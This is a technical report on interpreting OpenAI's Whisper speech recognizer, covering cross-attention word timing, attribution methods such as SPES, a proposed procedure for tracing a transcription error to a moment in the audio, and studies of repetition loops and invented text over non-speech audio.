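In 2024, the usual test counted a word as correct if its predicted start and end were within 200 ms of the true times. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of true words found, and is scored here out of 100. On 200 synthetic recordings with hand-marked word times, CrisperWhisper had an F1 of 84.7, and cross-attention alignment in Whisper large-v2 had 74.7. With added noise, the scores fell to 79.5 and 68.3.

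A tolerance of 200 ms is ten encoder frames, more than half the length of an average word in the French recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues studied. Wagner and colleagues also tested on recorded meetings, but Yeh and colleagues point out that the word times in that collection came from another program, although earlier studies had assumed they came from people.

Yeh and colleagues used tolerances of 20 to 100 ms and checked where each word ended. They found that the attention maps became sharper when they fed Whisper's finished transcript back to the decoder letter by letter. These are their F1 scores for Whisper medium on TIMIT:

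| Heads used | Text fed to the decoder | F1 within 50 ms | F1 within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed list | Usual tokens | 41.2 | 67.1 |
| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | Usual tokens | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Ten highest-scoring heads for each recording | Letters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Best head for each recording, chosen using the true times | Letters | 90.4 | 96.3 |

The Montreal Forced Aligner, a tool built to fit a known transcript to a recording, scored 91.0 and 98.0. So in nearly every recording, Whisper has at least one head that tracks word endings almost as well as this tool. It is hard to find that head without already knowing where the words end.

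Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, also found that the choice of heads affects alignment error. They tested Whisper base on Buckeye, a set of recorded interviews. Whisper's own procedure had an average error of 85 ms. Heads chosen using hand-marked recordings reduced it to 79 ms, while the single head that worked best overall raised it to 95 ms. This fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that the best head differs between recordings.

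The average error on TIMIT varies greatly with the method:

| Method | Average error | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, built-in word times | 148 ms | Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FA-Bench* |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo, using the add-on stable-ts | 77.5 ms | *Where Words Begin and End* |
| Whisper large-v3, eight selected heads | 42 ms | Zeyer and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, three selected heads, constant lag removed | 41.2 ms | *Where Words Begin and End* |
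| CrisperWhisper | 34.1 ms | Chu and colleagues |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 21.8 ms | Chu and colleagues |

The studies used different parts of TIMIT and counted boundaries differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The built-in times are much worse than the rest, mainly because they place both the start and the end of a word about 150 ms early. Chu and colleagues note that the word lengths are still correct to within 16 ms on average, so checking durations alone would not reveal the problem. Anyone who used these times to decide which frames to overwrite would choose a range about seven frames too early.

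The shift probably comes from how the software reads the heads rather than from misplaced encoder frames, since selected heads in the same model are off by only 42 ms. For comparison, four people who marked the same word boundaries in Buckeye differed by 26 ms on average, according to *Where Words Begin and End*.

The same study provides evidence that the encoder frames contain more precise timing than cross-attention reveals. It trained a version of Whisper large-v3, already fine-tuned on call-centre speech, to predict word boundaries, using 47 hours of recordings with boundaries that people had marked or corrected. Training only the decoder gave an average error of 12.3 ms on TIMIT, compared with 41.2 ms for the selected heads. Training the encoder too reduced the error to 10.5 ms. The training data included other TIMIT speakers, so the model may have learned TIMIT's conventions for marking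 boundaries, but the timing information must already have been in the frozen encoder's frames.

### The frames read and the audio behind them

A word time from cross-attention gives the position of the encoder frames that the decoder read, but doesn't show which audio shaped those frames. An encoder could move all the information about a word half a second later, and the word time would then be half a second late. Zeyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Conformer encoder learned to reverse the time order of the sequence.

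Attention weights may also only partly reflect which frames matter to the decoder. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested this with a more systematic version of Reid's experiment. They set each encoder frame to zero with a probability of 0.7, repeated this 20,000 times, and measured how much the decoder's prediction of each token changed. A frame is important for a token if the prediction changes a lot whenever that frame is zeroed.

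Cross-attention averaged over layers and heads had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.75 with these importance scores across models, languages and tasks. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 27 to 56%. Papi and colleagues instead use the unsquared correlation when they describe cross-attention as capturing 52 to 75% of the relevance. They tested Conformer models they had trained themselves, so the figures may differ for Whisper.

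They also measured importance in the input spectrogram by blanking out parts of it. Cross-attention matched these scores less well, with correlations of about 0.49 to 0.63. They attribute the difference to the encoder mixing information from different times. Some of the difference could also come from the method, because they had to reduce all the frequency bands in each stretch of the spectrogram to a single number before comparing it with attention.

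Zeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison for Whisper large-v3. As in the Jacobian test, they used derivatives, this time to measure how strongly the vector *x*(*t*) at one moment affects the log probability of each letter *a*:

*G*(*a*, *t*) = log ‖ ∂ log *p*(*a*) / ∂*x*(*t*) ‖.

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of the letter given the audio and the text so far. The best path through these scores, found much as with cross-attention, shows where the decoder reads if *x*(*t*) is an encoder output frame. If *x*(*t*) is a spectrogram column, the path shows which audio affected the letter through the encoder and decoder together.

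In Whisper large-v3, both paths put the words at nearly the same time. On Buckeye, boundaries from the spectrogram were 10 ms early on average, and those from the encoder output were 13 ms early. A streaming model tested the same way had boundaries 80 ms early at the spectrogram and 274 ms late at the output, so its encoder delayed the information by about a third of a second. Zeyer and colleagues gave louder moments more weight, which could pull both paths towards the actual speech, but they did the same for the streaming model and its delay was still obvious.

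This is good evidence that Whisper large-v3 keeps the main information about a word near the time it was spoken. The individual boundaries are less exact than the averages suggest, with a mean error of 53 ms from the spectrogram and 42 ms from the encoder output. The path also follows the strongest influence and ignores weaker ones. If the word "cooked", spoken two seconds earlier, slightly changed the probability of the "r" in "rice", the path would still place "rice" at its own sound.

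## Tracing a transcription error to a moment in the audio

Suppose Whisper writes "rice" where the speaker said "lice". Cross-attention gives a time for "rice", but the cause of the error may be elsewhere. The error comes from the audio between 4.0 and 4.4 seconds if changing that stretch corrects the word and changing other stretches of the same length does not.

The change has to correct the word, not just remove it, because deleting the stretch would make "rice" disappear whatever had caused the error. The other stretches matter because Whisper may have scored "lice" almost as high as "rice". If so, small changes almost anywhere in the clip could correct the word, and a correction at 4.0 seconds would be weak evidence that the error came from that moment.

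### A procedure for one wrong word

The procedure needs two recordings with the same words at the same times, one that Whisper transcribes incorrectly and one that it transcribes correctly. The easiest way to make such a pair is to add noise to a clean recording until the error appears. For an error in an ordinary recording, someone would have to repeat or synthesize the sentence and then line up the two versions.

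1. Find the start and end of the wrong word in the audio, allowing for the error in Whisper's own word times.
2. Replace the audio in that span with the clean version and run Whisper again. Do the same for several other spans of equal length, including any earlier word that might have influenced the error.
3. Go back to the noisy audio. After the last encoder layer, copy in the frames for the word's span from the clean recording.
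4. Go back to the noisy audio and its own frames, and change the text that the decoder continues from.

In steps 2 and 3, the decoder should continue from the same text each time. Otherwise, clean audio could correct an earlier word, which could then correct the one under study. The padding and the clip-wide loudness limit should also stay the same.

Replacing only a word's audio with a clean version still leaves noisy audio around it when the encoder computes the word's frames. Frames copied from a clean run were computed with clean audio around the word as well. If copying the frames improves the transcription more than replacing the audio, the extra improvement probably comes from context that the encoder had mixed into those frames.

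### The recovery score

A transcript shows only which word won. To measure smaller effects, one can compare the probabilities of the correct and the wrong word:

*L* = ln *p*(correct) − ln *p*(wrong).

These are the log-odds of the correct word against the wrong one. They are zero when the two words are equally likely and negative when the wrong word is ahead. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the noisy and the clean recording that a change closes:

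*R* = ( *L*changed − *L*noisy ) / ( *L*clean − *L*noisy ).

A score of 0 means the change made no difference, and 1 means it helped as much as cleaning the whole recording. The score can be negative if the change made the wrong word more likely. It becomes unstable if the noisy and clean recordings have almost the same log-odds, because the denominator is close to zero.

Many words consist of several tokens, so *p* has to be the probability of the whole word, including the probability that it ends after its last token. For example, the Italian *professore* ("male professor") is also the beginning of *professoressa* ("female professor"). *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this when studying how speech translation models select masculine or feminine forms, such as *curioso* and *curiosa* ("curious").

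Their results support comparing two words directly. They hid parts of the spectrogram and scored each part by its effect on *p*(*t*) / ( *p*(*t*) + *p*(*f*) ), where *t* is the word the model wrote and *f* is the alternative. This ratio depends only on the log-odds of *t* against *f*. The resulting maps correlated at 0.33 with maps for the written word alone, so they highlighted different parts of the sound. Maps made with a more common score, which subtracts the change in one probability from the change in the other, correlated at 0.93 with the written-word maps. When one word is far more likely than the other, its probability dominates that score.

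In translation into French, hiding the 5% of the spectrogram that mattered most changed over 70% of feminine forms to masculine ones, counting only cases where the model still wrote one of the two forms. The share of masculine forms that changed to feminine levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine form may be a default that needs no particular sound to trigger it. A wrong word in a transcript could also be a default, in which case no stretch of audio would account for it.

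### An invented example

All numbers in this example are made up. A speaker says "She combed it for an hour and found lice" while a fan runs in the background. Whisper writes "She cooked it for an hour and found rice". "Combed" lasts from 2.0 to 2.4 seconds and "lice" from 4.0 to 4.4 seconds. Whisper transcribes a clean recording of the same speech correctly.

| What changes | Decoder's text has | *p*("lice") | *p*("rice") | *L* | *R* |
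|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (noisy recording) | "cooked" | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 | 0 |
| Clean audio from 3.0 to 3.4 s | "cooked" | 0.11 | 0.78 | −1.96 | 0.03 |
| Clean audio for "combed" | "cooked" | 0.18 | 0.72 | −1.39 | 0.17 |
| Clean audio for "lice" | "cooked" | 0.36 | 0.54 | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clean encoder frames for "lice" | "cooked" | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Preceding text only | "combed" | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
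| Clean audio for "lice", and preceding text | "combed" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Everything (clean recording) | "combed" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 1 |

For clean audio at "lice", the recovery is (−0.41 + 2.08) / (2.08 + 2.08) = 0.40. That is far above the 0.03 for a span of the same length in the middle of the sentence, so the sound of the word matters. But "rice" is still more likely than "lice", which means the error doesn't come from this moment alone.

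The word two seconds earlier also contributed to the error. Cleaning the audio of "combed" helps a little even when the decoder's text still has "cooked", so some of the word's influence doesn't pass through the text. Copying in the clean frames for "lice" helps more than cleaning the audio of "lice", which suggests that the encoder carries part of this influence. Changing "cooked" to "combed" in the text has a larger effect, so the first error helped cause the second.

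The separate recovery scores don't have to sum to the combined score. Clean audio for "lice" and the corrected text recover 0.40 and 0.33 separately but 0.80 together. One example with one control span would be too little evidence in practice. A real test would use many control spans and several noise samples, and check that the word's recovery lies clearly outside the range of the controls.

### Tests of the separate steps

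Nobody seems to have published the whole procedure for Whisper. The closest study, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon et al., 2026), examines why some models reproduce mistakes in a benchmark's reference transcripts. It uses VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose transcripts often leave out or change words. For example, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and the transcript omits the "thank you". The study identified 1,113 such mistakes and counted how often each of 11 models made the same ones.

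Cohere-Transcribe, which had the highest rate, reproduced 30% of them. When the researchers cut the audio to the relevant words plus about one word and a quarter of a second on either side, the rate fell to 13%. When they instead added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of the full recording, it fell to 6%. In this model, distant audio can evidently affect whether the transcript matches the sound.

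Whisper large-v3 reproduced only 2% of the mistakes. The rate was 5% after cutting and 2% with the added conversation. The method technically works on Whisper, but Whisper made too few of these errors for the study to trace them.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about Whisper. Lebryk and colleagues silenced a spoken number, along with 120 ms on either side, and measured how likely the model still thought the number was. They compared this with a completely silent clip, keeping the decoder's text the same:

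λ = ( ln *p*(number | rest of the audio) − ln *p*(number | silence) ) / number of characters.

For Whisper large-v3, λ was 0.70, so the remaining audio made a four-character number about 16 times (*e*^2.8) as likely. When a synthetic voice read the same sentences, λ rose to 1.01, so Whisper does not seem to be recognizing the benchmark's speakers. Words spoken after the number, which the decoder's text doesn't yet contain, could help predict it. But a silent clip also lacks any sign that someone is speaking, which may account for part of the difference. The result doesn't show whether the encoder moved information into the number's frames or the decoder read other frames.

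In a third test, the researchers let the decoder read only the frames of an opening "Thank you, Mr President". Whisper large-v3 transcribed the phrase every time, so those frames were evidently enough, which Reid's experiment with missing frames could not show. However, the phrase is so common that the decoder may need little acoustic detail to write it.

| Step | Evidence from Whisper | Evidence from other models |
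|---|---|---|
| Find the word in the audio | Word times in several model sizes | Not needed |
| Cut or silence audio | Large-v3, but with few errors to explain | Lebryk and colleagues, ten other models |
| Replace noisy audio with clean audio | None | None |
| Copy in encoder frames | Tiny, using padding frames, in one clip | Lebryk and colleagues, three models, using frames from the isolated words |
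| Change the preceding text | Tiny, with padding as the only audio | *SPES*, described below |
| Compare the correct and wrong word | None | Conti and colleagues, speech translation |

In Cohere-Transcribe, Granite and Canary-Qwen, copying in frames computed from the isolated words often removed words that the model had wrongly added, but did not restore words it had left out. Lebryk and colleagues infer that the decoder can ignore frames that represent the speech faithfully. If Whisper's decoder did the same, the recovery score could be zero even when the copied frames were correct.

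### Mapping each token's dependence with SPES

The procedure needs a suspected span to start from and a clean recording. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither. It hides random parts of the spectrogram thousands of times and records how much each token's prediction changes, which gives a map of the audio that affects each token. It also hides earlier tokens to make a similar map for the text.

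To decide which parts to hide, the software groups neighbouring points of the spectrogram with similar energy into patches. These follow the shapes in the sound, such as the bands of energy in a vowel, better than a regular grid would. The software makes three sets, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second, so that it can hide nearby points together or separately. The number of patches grows with the length of the recording up to 7.5 seconds, then stays fixed.

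In each of 20,000 runs, SPES hides about half the patches by setting them to the recording's average energy. In another 2,000 runs, it replaces 40% of the earlier tokens with zero vectors. Hiding sound and text separately gave better maps than hiding both at once. After each run, SPES compares the original prediction *P* with the new one *Q* over the whole vocabulary:

*r* = Σ *P*(*v*) ln( *P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*) ), summed over all possible tokens *v*.

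This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical. If the change raises the probability of "lice" from 0.1 to 0.5, lowers that of "rice" from 0.8 to 0.4, and leaves those of all other tokens the same, *r* is about 0.39.

The score of a patch is the average of *r* over the runs in which it was hidden. If four runs give 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, a patch hidden in runs 1 and 2 gets a score of 0.70, while one hidden in runs 1 and 3 gets 0.45. With enough runs, the effects of the other hidden patches mostly average out. SPES then rescales the sound and text maps together to run from 0 to 1, so the scores show only relative importance.

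To check whether the maps reflect the model's behaviour, Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5% and measured the word error rate, capped at 100%. The area under the curve of error rate against percentage removed is high if the error rate rises sharply in the first few steps.

| Method | Deletion score (higher is better) | Size of explanation (lower is better) |
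|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.54 | 29.71 |
| SPES, using only the change in the token's own probability | 87.44 | 29.85 |
| Hiding single points of the spectrogram | 71.39 | 47.85 |
| Bubble Noise, which covers all but random oval areas with noise | 65.02 | 36.92 |

The comparison with Bubble Noise is uneven because that method is slow and the researchers gave it only 1,000 runs. When SPES also had only 1,000 runs, it still did better, scoring 75.22 with its usual patches and 79.71 with larger ones.

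The deletion score applies to whole sentences, so it doesn't test whether the map for a single word is right, and tracing an error depends on that. To check single words, the researchers compared the maps with word times from a separate aligner and found that the average score was higher inside a word's span than outside it. This test is easy to pass, because a map could have much of its weight outside the word and still have a higher average inside it.

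The text maps help identify tokens that depend little on sound. The sound maps had no clear centre for punctuation or for "years", which the model often predicted from a number just before it. The most recent token usually had the highest score in the text maps.

SPES does not take the correct word into account. A patch gets a high score whether hiding it makes "lice" more likely or makes the model write something unrelated. The version by Conti and colleagues fixes this by scoring one word against another. Hiding half of the sound also badly damages the recording, and a model may depend on different cues there than in the original.

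Fucci and colleagues tested SPES on their own Conformer models with 113 million parameters, partly to limit computation. Computing time grows with the square of a recording's length, and Whisper pads short clips to 30 seconds, so each of the 20,000 runs would need a full 30-second pass through the encoder. The value used for hidden patches would also have to change, because zero is the average energy in the researchers' spectrograms but a fixed energy level in Whisper's. That level could be loud in one clip and quiet in another.

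Papi and colleagues applied the same approach to encoder output frames. Comparing a word's map from the spectrogram with its map from the encoder output could show where context enters. If hiding the sound of "combed" affects "lice" but zeroing the output frames at "combed" doesn't, the encoder has probably moved the information before it reaches the decoder.

### Errors in words that someone spoke

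Some transcription errors cannot be traced to a specific moment in the audio. The table gives the expected results of the procedure for five kinds of error. These expectations are based on separate experiments that did not use the procedure.

| Error | Does it have a moment? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard sound | Yes | Clean audio at the word corrects it |
| Word changed by its context | Partly | The word and its context both have some effect |
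| Text from the decoder's language habits | No | The preceding text matters more than any audio span |
| Repetition loop | Perhaps at its start | Later repetitions depend on earlier ones |
| Invented text over noise or silence | A stretch, but not for each word | Removing the stretch removes the text |

A misheard sound is the simplest case, as when "the sky" becomes "this guy". But an odd sound at the time of an error doesn't prove that the sound caused it, because Whisper usually transcribes speech correctly despite odd sounds. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) tested WhisperX, a program built around Whisper large-v2, on 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts. In one slip, the speaker said something like "abit" instead of "about", just before the name "Mitt Romney".

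| | Intended word | Word as spoken | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in a sound | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Slips in a whole word | 43% | 31% | 26% |

Whisper wrote down a mispronunciation as spoken in only 2% of cases. Sometimes it wrote the intended word when the speaker had said a completely different one, as with "username" for "password". Unless the speaker went on to correct the slip, that word must have come from the surrounding speech or the decoder's text.

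When speakers broke off a wrong word partway through, Whisper wrote the intended word 43 percentage points more often than when they finished it. Alderete and colleagues suggest that a broken-off word is weaker evidence for the wrong choice, so context has more influence. But in an example like "there's a mov–, book talking about", the speaker says the intended word a moment later, so Whisper may have left out the fragment and transcribed "book". The software that sorted the transcripts was also only about 85% accurate on a sample the researchers checked.

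For words changed by their context, the most relevant evidence comes from the 153 sentences like "white lice" that Whisper large-v3 got wrong. Glazer and colleagues tried to undo these errors by blending activity from white noise into one part of the model at a time:

new activity = (1 − *a*) × original activity + *a* × activity from white noise.

The disturbance restored the spoken word in 136 of the 153 sentences (89%). Disturbing a part of the encoder worked in 130 sentences and disturbing a part of the decoder in 126, so at least 120 errors could be corrected in either place. An error therefore did not necessarily begin where it can be corrected.

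In a separate test of whether the encoder represents meaning, simple classifiers used the last encoder layer to predict which of two categories, such as countries or clothing, a spoken term belonged to. Their average accuracy was 85.6%, which shows that information about meaning is available in the encoder. But the classifiers used an average over all frames, so that information could come from any part of the clip.

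The results with white noise don't identify a time either, because the researchers disturbed whole components rather than the frames of one word. They also tried many components for each sentence, and since the two words sound alike, some of these errors may have been so marginal that almost any disturbance could reverse them. Making the same changes in sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly would show how often they create errors. A natural next step would be to use the procedure on these 153 sentences, with "white lice" spoken more clearly as the clean recording.

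### Text that comes from the decoder

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid ran Whisper tiny on padding with no speech to see which words the decoder would predict. After a one-word prompt, the 20 most likely next tokens followed common word pairs from the training transcripts, so the decoder has learned some language patterns even though it never trained on text alone.

An error from these patterns can't be traced to a moment in the audio. If a decoder writes "you" after "thank" without any sound to support it, no clean span will have much effect, but changing the preceding word will. The test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary transcription, because padding removes all evidence against the usual next word. When Reid overwrote the frames of a few words in real speech, the decoder left a gap instead of filling it.

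Repetition loops depend even more on text the decoder has already written, but the audio can trigger them. Glazer and colleagues observed that when someone said "hey" ten times, Whisper could write it hundreds of times. Very noisy speech and switches between languages could also start a loop.

To find the mechanism behind repetition loops, researchers collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to cause them in Whisper large-v3. They then replaced the output of one decoder part at a time with its output for a clean recording, or set it to zero. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Within layer 18, changing a single head reduced repetition by 78%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect.

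Since cross-attention is involved, a loop does not come purely from the decoder's language modeling. The decoder may be returning to the same frames or failing to move on from them, though the experiment doesn't show which. The first repeated word is the useful target for attribution, because testing a much later repetition would mostly measure the effect of the earlier ones. One could stop the decoder just before that word, replace different stretches of audio, and compare the probability of repeating with that of the correct next word.

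### Invented text over noise and silence

In a study of non-speech audio, Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings that contained no speech. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another tenth, probably because its training data included video transcripts.

The words do not seem to come from particular sounds. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* reports a test on 200 of these recordings, cut or repeated to different lengths. Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. When it did, the text matched its output for the original recording in fewer than a third of cases. The same noise can therefore produce "thank you" at one length and different text, or none, at another.

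The stretch of audio that triggers invented text can still be easy to find. In recordings that combined speech with other sounds, Whisper had a word error rate of 104.8%. When a separate speech detector first removed the parts without speech, the rate fell to 8.0%. The invented words therefore depend on the non-speech stretches as a whole, even though no single word matches a sound within them. However, removing those stretches also shortens the clip, and length has an effect of its own. Adding only silence to correctly transcribed speech also led to loops or stock phrases in 17.1% of cases, compared with 21.1% for other sounds.

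The encoder already shows signs of invented text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from encoder activity whether Whisper would treat a non-speech recording as speech. For large-v3, their average AUC was 0.77 with the ordinary frame vectors and 0.80 with sparse autoencoder features. Later layers generally gave better predictions.

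The researchers then shifted ten of these features in the last encoder layer. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 86.9% to 29.0%. The error rate on clear English speech rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%, but errors on Chinese speech increased severalfold. An earlier method, Calm-Whisper, had achieved a similar reduction on one of the test sets by switching off a few attention heads in the decoder, so changes to either the encoder or the decoder can prevent the error, as with the "white lice" sentences.

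These labels come from Whisper's own confidence scores, not from people checking the transcripts. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used real speech with human labels. It found that classifiers using the decoder's internal activity detected invented text better than methods based on the transcript or a language model.

No one has shown that either kind of detector can find when an error begins. Aparin and colleagues averaged the encoder's activity over the whole clip before classifying it, so a cough at 3 seconds and the same cough at 20 seconds could give nearly the same result. Applying the classifier to short runs of frames might locate a suspicious stretch. Testing whether that stretch caused the error would then require replacing the audio there and, for comparison, in other stretches of equal length.
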